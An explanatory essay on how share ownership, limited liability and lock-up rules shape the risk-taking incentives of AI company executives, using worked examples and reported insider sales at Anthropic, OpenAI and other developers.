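# The personal incentives of AI company executives, and who bears the loss when a developer fails

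## Private stakes and public risk

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train advanced general-purpose AI models. Their executives decide how long to test a new model and when to release it. Many of them also own shares in the company, so a decision that goes well can make them much richer. If it goes badly, they lose money too, but much of the loss can fall on lenders, suppliers, staff, or people with no connection to the company. This imbalance may affect how much risk executives take.

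Moral hazard is the tendency to take greater risks when one does not bear their full consequences, as defined in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025). Economists usually expect people in that position to take too many risks. For example, a driver with generous insurance may stop locking the car. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, applies the term to AI because harm falls on users and the wider community while competition pushes developers away from precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly states that companies may have too little reason to spend money on preventing harms, since many of the possible harms fall on third parties.

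Both works are about companies, but the people inside companies make the decisions. How much moral hazard a particular chief executive faces depends on what they own and on what the law lets everyone else recover. This is easier to follow using a small company as an example.

### One small company

Suppose Ana starts a company that makes industrial cleaning fluid. She puts in $1 million of her own money and receives all one million of its shares. A bank lends the company $3 million, secured on the factory, so the bank can have the factory sold if the company does not repay. Suppliers deliver another $1 million of goods on credit. The company now has $5 million of assets and $4 million of debts. The $1 million left after debts is the value of the company's equity, or ownership, so each of Ana's shares is worth $1.

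Equity changes by a much larger percentage than the value of the company's assets. If the assets grow by 40 percent, from $5 million to $7 million, the debts are still $4 million, so Ana's equity triples from $1 million to $3 million.

Now suppose the assets shrink to $3.5 million. The company owes more than it has, which makes it insolvent, and people collect in a fixed order. The *Investor Bulletin* on bankruptcy from the SEC, which regulates US stock markets, puts bondholders, suppliers and employees ahead of the holders of common stock, who are last in line and usually get nothing. FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives the order as secured creditors, then unsecured creditors, then stockholders. Larger companies have more layers. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists subordinated debt and preferred stock between ordinary unsecured bonds and common stock. In Ana's case, the bank takes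 its $3 million from the sale of the factory. The suppliers share the last $500,000, or 50 cents for each dollar they are owed, and Ana gets nothing.

She also pays nothing more. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested and no more, whatever the company owes. Ana's loss is $1 million if the creditors come up half a million short, and it is still $1 million if they come up half a billion short. (A bank lending to a real company this small would often demand a personal guarantee from Ana, which gives away part of the protection. Shareholders in large companies rarely sign such things.)

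Stock options shift the balance between gain and loss further in the holder's favor. Ben, the company's chemist, has the right to buy 10,000 shares at $1 each. If the shares reach $3, he can buy them for $10,000, sell them for $30,000 and keep the $20,000 difference. If they fall to zero, he leaves the option unused. He loses any salary he gave up to get it, but unlike Ana, he didn't have to invest savings.

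Employee equity of this kind is a large part of what AI developers are worth on paper. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.1 trillion based on existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion including securities such as stock options and restricted stock (shares with conditions attached).

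### Two senses of failure

An AI company can fail by running out of money or by doing great harm to the public, and different people bear the loss in each case.

When a company collapses financially, its investors, lenders, suppliers and staff bear the losses. All of them chose to deal with the company, and most could ask for something in return for the risk. Ana's bank asked for the factory as security, and her suppliers could have insisted on cash. These protections are incomplete, and a junior employee has much less bargaining power than a bank.

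National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, reports contractual obligations of $895.4 billion as of early November 2026, not counting another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments. Much of this is for computing power that Anthropic must pay for whether or not it uses it, while its revenue depends on how much its customers use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* cites the company's own warning that if growth slows, these fixed bills could strain its cash and raise the chance of default. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the filing's figures of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, and considers the company profitable for most practical purposes. The obligations do not mean that a collapse is near, but if one did come, cloud providers and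 chip suppliers would be among the biggest losers.

In a public disaster, some of the losses fall on people who have no contract with the company. Suppose Ana's factory leaks into a river and does $50 million of damage to a town downstream, and the company has no insurance. The company still has $5 million of assets, and the bank still takes $3 million from the factory. That leaves $2 million to cover the $1 million owed to suppliers and the $50 million owed to the town. Victims normally rank alongside other unsecured creditors, so they all get about 4 cents on the dollar. Ana loses her $1 million, while the townspeople lose around $48 million and never had a chance to charge the company a higher price for putting them in danger.

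Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Liability beyond what the company can pay does not deter it.

A company can fail in one of these senses without failing in the other. A developer might borrow too much and go bankrupt without hurting anyone outside the business. It might also do serious harm and stay solvent because nobody can prove where the harm came from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace among those that companies have the least incentive to prevent. When nobody can trace the harm to the company, the order in which creditors are paid doesn't matter to the victims, because they have no claim they can prove.

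### Selling, gambling and looting

Selling shares, taking excessive risks and looting have different effects and require different evidence to establish, but people often conflate them when insiders grow rich at a risky company.

In an ordinary sale, Ana sells 200,000 of her shares to an outside investor for $200,000. The money comes from the buyer, so the company still has $5 million of assets and $4 million of debts, and its creditors are no worse off. Insiders sell in the same way in a stock-market listing. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders sold a total of more than 23 million shares in the offering, which comes to about $1.9 billion at the $83 offer price. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) disclosed in advance that existing holders would be selling and that the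 company would receive none of the proceeds from those shares.

After the sale, Ana has $200,000 that is safe whatever happens to the company, and the investor carries that part of the risk. But people sell shares to pay taxes, buy houses, give to charity, or avoid the risk of keeping all their savings in one place, so the sale alone is not evidence of how carefully Ana runs the factory. Wealth extraction means the movement of money from a company, or from its investors, to insiders before losses are known. An honest sale can fit that description years later if the company fails, so the term does not establish what anyone intended.

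Excessive risk-taking is about what the company does. Suppose Ana can bet the business on a new product with even odds. Success would raise the assets from $5 million to $7 million, and failure would cut them to $2 million. On average the company ends up with $4.5 million, so the bet destroys value. Ana sees it differently:

| | No bet | Success | Failure | Average of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
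| Company's assets | $5m | $7m | $2m | $4.5m |
| Creditors receive | $4m | $4m | $2m | $3m |
| Ana's equity | $1m | $3m | $0 | $1.5m |

On average, Ana gains $500,000 and her creditors lose $1 million. This is risk-shifting, which means choosing a riskier course because owners keep the gains while creditors or victims bear the worst losses. Ana has not necessarily broken any law by taking the bet, and she badly wants it to succeed. A risk is excessive when its expected losses, added up over everyone who bears them, outweigh its expected gains. Some large gambles are not excessive. A bet that could take the assets to $12 million at the same odds would be worth taking even if Ana had to cover every loss herself.

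Looting is stranger than gambling on a company's success, because the looter does not need the company to succeed. The classic account, *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993), studies a run of financial crises in the 1980s, including the collapse of many American savings and loans, or thrifts, whose deposits the government insured. It contrasts owners who "go for broke", gambling on success, with owners who "go broke" for profit at society's expense.

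In Akerlof and Romer's model of looting, an owner does best by running her company well if it is truly worth more to her than the most she can pay herself now. If she can pay herself more than it is worth, she does best by borrowing enough to do so and letting the company default later. Suppose Ana's company is worth $1 million to her, but inflated accounts and a careless lender let her pay herself $2 million today. She can take the $2 million and walk away from the debts. From then on, an extra dollar of future profit is worth nothing to her, since it would go to the creditors. She has no reason even to keep the machines running, so Akerlof and Romer expect the damage to be far larger than the sum the looter takes.

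Akerlof and Romer's best evidence that some thrift owners were doing something other than gambling is how little those owners cared about getting their money back. Some thrifts did not have borrowers fill in loan applications, although a person betting on a loan wants to know whether the borrower can pay. Owners who skipped that step acted as though someone else would bear the losses, and Akerlof and Romer remark that they were right.

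The theory requires a lender who keeps supplying money on terms that let borrowers exploit them. Government guarantees made this possible at the thrifts. Akerlof and Romer accept that private lenders will not repeatedly lend on such terms, so applying the model to an AI developer requires first identifying a lender who would. An accusation of looting would need evidence that payments to insiders exceeded what the company was worth and that they neglected its future. Evidence of excessive risk-taking would have to include what the managers knew about a danger and what they did about it, and a list of share sales is not enough to establish either charge.

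### Why AI developers are a hard case

All of this also applies to a company that makes cleaning fluid, but three features make AI developers a harder case. One is how much their executives can gain. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each of the seven founders, so a one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of each founder's holding by more than $240 million.

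The possible harms are larger still. Friedman compares them to Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost an estimated $16 trillion in the United States alone. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its November share sales raised roughly another $105 billion for the company before fees. The total of about $237 billion would pay for one Katrina and most of a second if the company had no other use for the money. A pandemic would cost more than sixty times that sum. The $1.5 trillion valuation would not help, because it is the price investors put on future profits and would fall just as the claims arrived. Insurance may not cover the rest either. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that the entire insurance industry might lack the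 capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Control is also concentrated among a few people. At Anthropic, a company owned jointly by the founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The arrangement could protect cautious founders from impatient investors, but it could equally protect founders who turn out to be reckless.

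There are decent reasons to doubt that personal wealth explains very much here. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) objects that the judgment-proof model assumes a decision-maker who cares only about the money they have now, which doesn't describe most people. Leaders of AI companies also have reputations and families, and they would be among the dead in the worst disasters. Friedman argues that each developer has reason to cut corners for fear that its rivals will, and even a chief executive who owned no shares would feel that pressure. These are good objections to treating money as the whole explanation, but they don't show that it has no effect. The people who feel the pressure to race are often those who stand to profit from winning.

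The effect of executives' personal incentives depends on equity structures, limited liability and weak accountability. Equity structures determine who gains when the company's value rises, and those who gain include more people than the founders. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that developers hoping to keep to a public mission must consider everyone paid in equity, because staff with shares can press for profit as hard as any outside investor. Limited liability determines how much of the loss the owners can leave to others if the company fails.

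Accountability means that someone can stop a bad decision or make the person responsible answer for it. Taking power from shareholders does not automatically give it to the public. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024), which discusses structures that have since changed, points out that a board that chooses its own successors escapes shareholder votes and lawsuits, which are among the few checks on an ordinary board. The standard criticism of guardians with a public mission, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), is that they will do too little, because nothing rewards them for defending the mission while founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to give way.

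## What the leaders of AI developers own and what they can sell

How much an executive would gain from success, or lose in a collapse, depends on what they own and how much of it they have already turned into cash. The public record is uneven. In the United States, directors and senior officers of a listed company must report their trades in its shares to the SEC on Form 4 within two business days, and a company going public must list its main shareholders in its prospectus. Private companies have no such duties. Outsiders can therefore track the holdings of Anthropic's founders almost to the share, while much of what they know about OpenAI comes from court testimony and news reports.

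| Developer | What leaders hold | What they have sold | When they can sell more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders: about 241 to 245 million shares each before the listing | About $280 million each in November 2026 | Up to 29% by mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November 2027 |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman: about $30 billion. Sam Altman: no direct equity | Over 600 sellers, $6.6 billion in total, in October 2025 | When the company arranges another sale, or after a listing |
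| SpaceX, which includes xAI | Elon Musk: the largest stake | Nothing in the June 2026 listing | June 2027 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: about 13% | Shares at various times, through preset trading plans | Whenever insider-trading rules allow |
| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin: several percent each | Shares at various times | Whenever insider-trading rules allow |

### Anthropic's founders

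Anthropic's seven founders own almost identical stakes. As of September 30, 2026, their share counts ranged from 241,408,940 for Daniela Amodei, the president, to 245,259,100 for her brother Dario, the chief executive, according to prospectus figures reported by Financial Express. The counts include some stock options and restricted stock, and Dario Amodei's also includes shares he votes on behalf of other people.

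Because the founders hold equal stakes, those responsible for safety stand to gain or lose as much from the share price as the chief executive does. According to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*, Chris Olah leads research into what happens inside AI systems, and Sam McCandlish is responsible for the systems' technical design and for the policies meant to reduce their risks. No founder stands to make far more than the others by releasing a model early, but each has a very large financial interest when judging whether to delay one.

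The founders' sales in the November listing were also equal. Each sold 3,378,378 shares to the underwriters, the banks that buy shares from the sellers and place them with investors, for about $280.4 million before costs and taxes, or $1.96 billion across all the founders. Anthropic had first marketed the shares at $70 to $78. At the $74 midpoint, each founder's shares were worth almost exactly $250 million, so the founders probably chose that sum and calculated the number of shares from it. Strong demand then raised the price, which added about $30 million to each sale, as Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) points out.

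Some commentators read the sales as a sign that the founders expected trouble. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, suggested that they "saw the writing on the wall", but conceded that nobody can determine their motives. The shares had fallen below $83 within four trading sessions, so the founders had sold at a higher price than they could have got by then.

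The timing is weak evidence of anything, though. Anthropic announced the sales in advance, and the founders' price was fixed before the public could trade. If the founders could have sold at the first public trade, which was at $111.50, each would have made about $96 million more. The price later recovered to about $126 on December 4, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. Anyone who treats the November fall as proof of the founders' foresight would have to count the December rise against it, but neither price change shows what they were thinking.

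Dario Amodei still has nearly all of his stake at risk, since he sold only about 1.4 percent of his shares by Novaknown's calculation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO* reports that he kept 202.8 million shares and restricted stock units directly, plus 35.9 million shares through trusts. Together, these are worth about $30 billion at $126 a share. If the share price falls by $1.20, he loses more on paper than he made from the sale.

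So he still has an enormous interest in the share price, but he also has about $280 million, less tax, that he would keep if Anthropic collapsed. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company would be ruined by its failure, which may make them careful. A founder with a few hundred million dollars elsewhere would lose far more than that and still be very rich. People quote the 1.4 percent to show that the founders are still committed, or the $280 million to show that they have cashed out. Both figures are correct, but the 1.4 percent indicates how much the founders would gain from success, while the $280 million indicates how much failure would hurt them.

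An insider's holding can shrink without the insider deciding to sell. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic CEO 达里奥 · 阿莫代伊出售 337.8 万股股票，IPO 当天套现约 2.8 亿美元* (2026), reports that Anthropic withheld another 345,011 of Amodei's shares on November 19 to cover the income tax on restricted stock that had vested. Those shares were worth about $29 million at the offer price.

### When Anthropic's insiders can sell

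Most of the founders' remaining shares are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a stock-market listing. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the founders' restriction ends on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its third-quarter 2027 results or 365 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They can sell up to 29 percent of the locked-up shares earlier, from the second trading day after the first-quarter results or 180 days after the prospectus (mid-May 2027), whichever comes first.

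That early release is much larger than the November sale that attracted attention. If the agreement covers all of Dario Amodei's shares, 29 percent is about 69 million shares, or twenty times what he sold then. Selling them at $126 a share would bring in $8.7 billion. He may sell none of them, since the lock-up only sets the earliest date on which he can.

Banks ask for lock-ups to prevent heavy insider selling from pushing down the price for new investors, and a year is usually long enough for that. But a year is a short time in which to find out whether a powerful AI system is safe, because many of the harms discussed in the previous section are delayed or hard to trace. An executive could approve a risky model shortly after a listing and be free to sell every share before anyone knew whether the model had caused harm.

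Other insiders could sell much sooner. Non-founder directors and officers, along with current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day of trading. Four more releases, which also cover certain other shareholders, bring the total to about 1.6 billion shares within 76 days, almost twice the 825 million that Anthropic initially planned to offer. These are maximums, and Financial Express cautions that they do not predict how much people will sell.

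Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, sold shares about a week after the listing. According to the Form 4 he filed with the SEC (2026), on November 27 he used stock options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them all the same day at an average of about $90.60. He paid $1.1 million and received $75.2 million. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German site AktienCheck, reports that Anthropic had filed a separate prospectus for insider resales that listed Rao as a possible seller. The same shares would have brought him about $29 million more a week later.

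MarketBeat describes the sale as a 29 percent cut in Rao's position, which is misleading because it counts only the shares he owned directly. It ignores his remaining options on 11.1 million shares and the options on another 1.5 million held by a trust he controls. With those included, he sold about 5 percent of his interest. The options he kept were worth roughly $1.6 billion at the December 4 price, but he has to stay at the company until 2028 to receive all of them.

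Unlike Ben, the chemist in the earlier example, who had little to lose, Rao would lose a great deal if the shares fell. His options let him buy shares at $1.299 that sell for $126, so if the price halved, the options would lose about half their value. An option that has gained this much gives its holder nearly as much reason to fear a fall as a share would.

Staff face different rules. Mint reports in *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the company's first results. After that, most of them must use a plan under SEC Rule 10b5-1, which commits them in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. Because of this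 wait, employees on these plans can't respond to a bad safety test result by selling the next day.

The Form 4s for the Amodeis' and Rao's sales do not report such plans. This matters little for the Amodeis, because the prospectus had already disclosed their sale and the banks set the price. It matters more for Rao, who sold on the open market and, as chief financial officer, knows the company's accounts better than almost anyone. That doesn't mean he used inside knowledge, but a preset plan would have made it easier to tell whether he did.

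Novaknown reports that at least one insider bought shares instead of selling them. Chris Liddell, a director, bought 60,240 shares at the offer price for about $5 million. It also says that only eight officers and directors have to report their trades. Employees and consultants do not, so if many researchers sold at once, the public could see the extra trading but not who was selling.

### Selling before a company is listed

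Shares in a private company are hard to sell because they don't trade on an exchange and the company can usually block a transfer. Many AI developers let shareholders sell through a tender offer, an organized sale in which the buyers are outside investors or the company itself. The company usually decides who may take part, sets a price, and limits how much each person can sell.

In October 2025 more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares through a tender offer, an average of just under $11 million per seller. No one could sell more than $30 million. The sellers were able to do this before OpenAI had gone public or made a profit.

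Anthropic ran a smaller program in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, current and former staff with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a price that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Anyone who sold missed a large gain on those shares. By November 2026 the company's valuation was more than twenty times higher, although the share price rose by less because Anthropic had issued many new shares.

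In this program, Anthropic bought back the shares with its own money, whereas Ana sold hers to an outside investor. Anthropic was raising billions, so it could afford a buyback worth several hundred million dollars. If a company heading for insolvency did the same, it would be paying insiders with money that would otherwise go to its creditors.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of its founders, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that his stake is worth about $30 billion. That is about the same as Dario Amodei's holding at its December price. Brockman's figure is less certain because it depends on what investors paid in a recent private deal, whereas Amodei's shares have a price that changes every second. Brockman would struggle to sell $30 billion of shares unless OpenAI were listed.

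In late November 2026, Tangermann described OpenAI as looking to follow Anthropic onto the stock market. A listing would require a prospectus showing what OpenAI's directors and top executives own.

### Leaders of larger companies

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed his AI developer xAI in early 2026 and went public in June. It initially raised $75 billion by selling new shares at $135 each; existing shareholders sold none in the offering. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) reports that Musk's stake was locked for 366 days with no early release. Most other holders could sell in stages.

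Musk's terms are stricter than those of Anthropic's founders, who sold shares when the company went public and can sell more after six months. But a lock-up on one company's shares may reveal little about a person's overall finances. Musk could still raise a lot of cash during the year in which he can't sell SpaceX shares, because he also owns a large stake in Tesla, which the lock-up does not cover. Tesla has disclosed that he pledged some of his Tesla shares as security for loans.

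At Meta and Google, AI is one part of a much older business that earns most of its money from advertising. Both companies have been listed for well over a decade, so their founders' lock-ups expired long ago. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, can sell his shares whenever insider-trading law permits.

AI probably matters less to Zuckerberg's wealth, as a proportion of his fortune, than to the wealth of someone at a specialist developer, but he gains more in dollars from the same increase in his company's value. He owns about 13 percent of Meta, so if a new model added $10 billion to the company's value, his shares would rise by $1.3 billion. WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* puts each Anthropic founder's stake after the listing at about 3.2 percent, so the same increase at Anthropic would be worth $320 million to each of them.

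Zuckerberg also has more to lose than the head of a company that only develops AI, since a disaster at Meta's AI division could damage Meta's unrelated advertising business.

The holdings of the people who run AI work day to day inside these companies are harder to assess. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, came from Scale AI, a data company he co-founded. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale in 2025, and the money went to Scale's shareholders, including Wang. He had made a fortune from AI before he took responsibility for any Meta model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his co-founders sold their start-up to Google in 2014. Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes the holdings of its directors and a few top executives each year, but has not usually included Hassabis.

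### Sam Altman's outside investments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appears to be an exception. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. OpenAI has said that his only interest is indirect, through a small early investment by a fund of Y Combinator, a start-up investor he used to run. He also received no shares when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

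But a leader can profit from a company's decisions without owning shares in it. Suppose Carla owns no shares in the AI developer she runs, but owns 10 percent of a power company worth $2 billion, so her stake is worth $200 million. The developer then invests $500 million in the power company, at a price that values the existing business at $4 billion. Carla's stake is now worth $400 million on paper. If the power company later fails, the developer loses its $500 million, and Carla bears none of that loss.

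A supply contract can have a similar effect. A promise to buy electricity or chips for ten years makes the supplier more valuable, because investors can count on the income. Developers now sign some of the largest supply contracts in the world, so even a modest stake in a supplier that gets one can be worth a lot.

Altman's investments in two OpenAI partners have attracted this kind of concern. He put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company trying to generate electricity, in 2021 and chaired its board for years. Under one proposal, OpenAI would have invested about $500 million in Helion while Altman was a major investor. Altman also personally backed Cerebras, a chip-maker from which OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy more than $10 billion of computing power. Cerebras went public in May at $185 a share, so any shares Altman still owns now have a market price.

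OpenAI could have good reasons for both deals. It needs huge amounts of electricity and computing power, few companies can supply them, and a well-connected technology investor will often own part of a suitable supplier. The overlap means that Altman could gain from a deal that was bad for OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI paid too much or that he steered the decision.

Altman has reportedly borrowed against his shares in start-ups, as many wealthy founders do. A person with $100 million of shares might borrow $20 million from a bank and offer the shares as security. They get cash without selling, usually owe no tax on it, and keep any future gains. But if the shares lose most of their value, the bank can demand repayment or more security, perhaps when the borrower has little cash. A leader who has borrowed this way has an extra reason to keep the value of those start-ups high, and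 a large contract with a famous developer is a good way to do that.

These dealings have led to an inquiry by the House Oversight Committee and a letter from six attorneys general. Both are requests for answers, not findings that Altman did anything wrong. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, has replied that Altman disclosed his interests and was recused from the decisions concerned.

If that is accurate, OpenAI handled the conflict of interest in the usual way. American company law generally allows a deal in which an executive has a personal interest, as long as the executive discloses it and people with no personal interest in the deal approve it in good faith. A total ban would prevent some deals that benefit the company.

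Recusal works less well when the person who steps aside is the chief executive. The staff who negotiate the contract still report to him on everything else, and they may know which suppliers he has invested in. He also still sets the company's wider strategy. If he decides that OpenAI should build data centers as fast as possible, demand for power and chips will rise, even if he never votes on a contract with Helion or Cerebras. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this matters while OpenAI is private. A listed company has to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, so a prospectus from OpenAI would disclose at least some of the terms.

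## How limited liability changes which risks are worth taking

Shares give executives part of every gain in a company's value, while limited liability caps their losses. The cap matters most in a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

When an accident happens, a company's owners lose the amount of the harm or the value of the company's assets, whichever is smaller. Harm beyond the value of the assets costs them nothing more. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes an accident and owes $100,000. That person has no more financial reason to prevent the accident than if they owed only $30,000.

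According to Shavell, limited liability leads companies to take up some activities they should avoid. For example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Limited liability also leads companies to spend too little on safety once they have started an activity.

An owner will spend too little on safety if an accident would cause more harm than the owner's assets could cover. Let x be the cost of precautions and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. Let H be the harm an accident would cause and A the owner's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)H, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, is as low as possible. The owner minimizes x + p(x)A instead, because A is the most the owner can lose. Each reduction in the chance of an accident is worth less to the owner than to society, so the owner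 stops spending sooner.

Suppose Ana's uninsured factory has a 2 percent chance of a leak that would do $50 million of damage, and a safety valve would cut the chance to 1 percent. The valve prevents $500,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying at any price below that. But Ana can lose no more than her $1 million of equity, so a one-point cut in the chance of losing it is worth only $10,000 to her. If the valve costs $100,000, she won't buy it.

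As an exception, an owner can in theory take too much care. If the factory leaks, Ana loses everything, including any money she didn't spend on the valve. That money would have gone to the victims, so in a sense they pay for part of the valve, and this discount can lead her to spend too much on safety. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that owners never take excessive care when precautions only reduce the size of the harm. The discount is also tiny for rare disasters. With a 1 percent chance of a leak, it takes about 1 percent off the price of the valve.

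The legal rule makes a bigger difference. So far, Ana has faced strict liability, which means she owes damages for a leak however careful she was. Under a negligence rule, she owes damages only if she failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the valve costs $15,000 and a court would expect a reasonable factory owner to have one. Under strict liability, Ana still doesn't buy it, because it saves her only $10,000. Under negligence, she would owe nothing for a leak if she had the valve, so buying it removes the whole 2 percent chance of losing her $1 million. That is worth $20,000 to her, so she buys it.

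American law mostly exposes AI developers to negligence claims, but this restrains them less than it might. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask whether a company took well-established precautions, and rarely whether it should have engaged in the activity at all. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably owe nothing if a criminal got around the model's safeguards, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Negligence law therefore gives developers a strong reason to run the standard tests, but much less reason to hold back a model that passes them.

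Lenders face a version of the same problem, which the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described in 1976. Because lenders expect gambles like Ana's even-odds bet on a new product, they charge more interest or forbid certain gambles in the loan contract. If the bank expects Ana to gamble, she pays a higher interest rate whether or not she does, so she may be glad to sign a promise not to. A town downstream has no contract with her that could include such a promise, so limited liability distorts decisions more when the danger is harm to the public than when it is an ordinary bankruptcy.

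### An illustration: launch now or delay

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. An AI developer has finished a new model. If it launches now, the company will be worth $1 trillion, but there is a 2 percent chance that the model causes a disaster costing $20 trillion, a little more than Friedman's figure for the coronavirus pandemic. If it spends longer on safety, the company will be worth only $900 billion, but the chance of the disaster falls to 0.2 percent.

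Suppose also that after a disaster the company pays victims its full pre-disaster value. This assumption is generous, since that value would probably collapse before the company paid.

| Expected value, in billions of dollars | Launch now | Delay | Effect of launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 980 | 898.2 | +81.8 |
| Everyone else | −380 | −38.2 | −341.8 |
| Total | 600 | 860 | −260 |

If the company launches, its owners have a 98 percent chance of keeping $1 trillion, which is worth $980 billion on average. If it delays, they have a 99.8 percent chance of keeping $900 billion, which is worth $898.2 billion on average. Launching is therefore better for the owners, but it is much worse for everyone else, because a disaster after a launch would leave them with $19 trillion in losses that the company could not pay. Counting both groups, delay is better by $260 billion on average.

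The owners would make the same choice if the disaster cost $200 trillion, since they would still lose only the company. Weil makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care if the harm were even greater.

With these probabilities, launching is better for society as long as the disaster would cost less than about $5.6 trillion. The owners would launch in that case too, so under limited liability their interests conflict with the public's only if the disaster would cost more than that.

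Owners with limited liability still have a reason to care about safety, because they don't want to lose a trillion-dollar company. They would accept the delay if it reduced the company's value by less than about $18 billion. But when everyone's losses count, the delay is worth having even if it costs the company up to $360 billion, about twenty times as much.

### What one executive stands to gain

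Suppose an executive owns 2 percent of the company. Launching makes them about $1.64 billion richer on average, which is 2 percent of the owners' $81.8 billion gain and already accounts for the chance that their shares become worthless.

A large enough personal penalty would change this. Launching raises the chance of disaster by 1.8 percentage points, so the penalty, on top of the loss of the shares, would have to be more than $1.64 billion divided by 0.018, or about $91 billion. Hardly anyone has that much, and an executive whose fortune was in the company would have much less after it failed. Taking away limited liability would not solve the problem, because a court can't collect money that a person doesn't have. Shavell (2005) models this situation and finds that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause will engage in risky activities too often.

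A smaller stake doesn't change the choice either. Whatever the size of the stake, the extra penalty has to be about four and a half times what the shares would be worth after a successful launch. A researcher with $10 million of shares would have to face an extra loss of about $45 million. (A prison sentence could have a similar effect without requiring any money, but only if prosecutors could prove a crime.)

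The $91 billion figure assumes that the executive cares equally about every dollar, which few people do. The difference between $18 billion and $20 billion would barely affect someone's life, whereas falling from $18 billion to nothing would be a catastrophe. Economists often allow for this by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. On that assumption, an executive with less than about $60 million outside the company would delay, because a disaster would cost them nearly everything they had, while an executive with more than that would launch.

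The $60 million threshold roughly quantifies the earlier point that executives with money outside the company have less to fear from its failure. It depends heavily on how much the person dislikes risk and is not a prediction about anyone.

### Evidence from pollution and oil drilling

No one has tested this theory on AI developers, who have not yet caused a disaster of the relevant kind. The best evidence comes from industrial pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020, later published in the *Journal of Finance*) examined what happened when American companies became less exposed to their subsidiaries' cleanup costs.

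Under the Superfund law of 1980, the federal government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, and some cost far more. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some parts of the country held its parent company liable if the parent had the ability to control it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected that test and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly ran the polluting plant.

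The ruling affected parent companies much more in regions where courts had used the broad test than in regions where they already used a narrow one. Akey and Appel used data on 6,953 parent companies to compare how pollution changed at plants in the two groups. They compared plants that belonged to the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so a nationwide change in demand for one chemical could not explain the result.

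Over the next five years, toxic pollution of the ground rose by about 5 to 9 percent more at plants whose parent companies had gained protection. These plants had cut back on prevention. Changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution fell by 15 to 17 percent, while cheaper measures such as better record-keeping did not change. Higher production does not explain the extra pollution, because output and employment did not change detectably.

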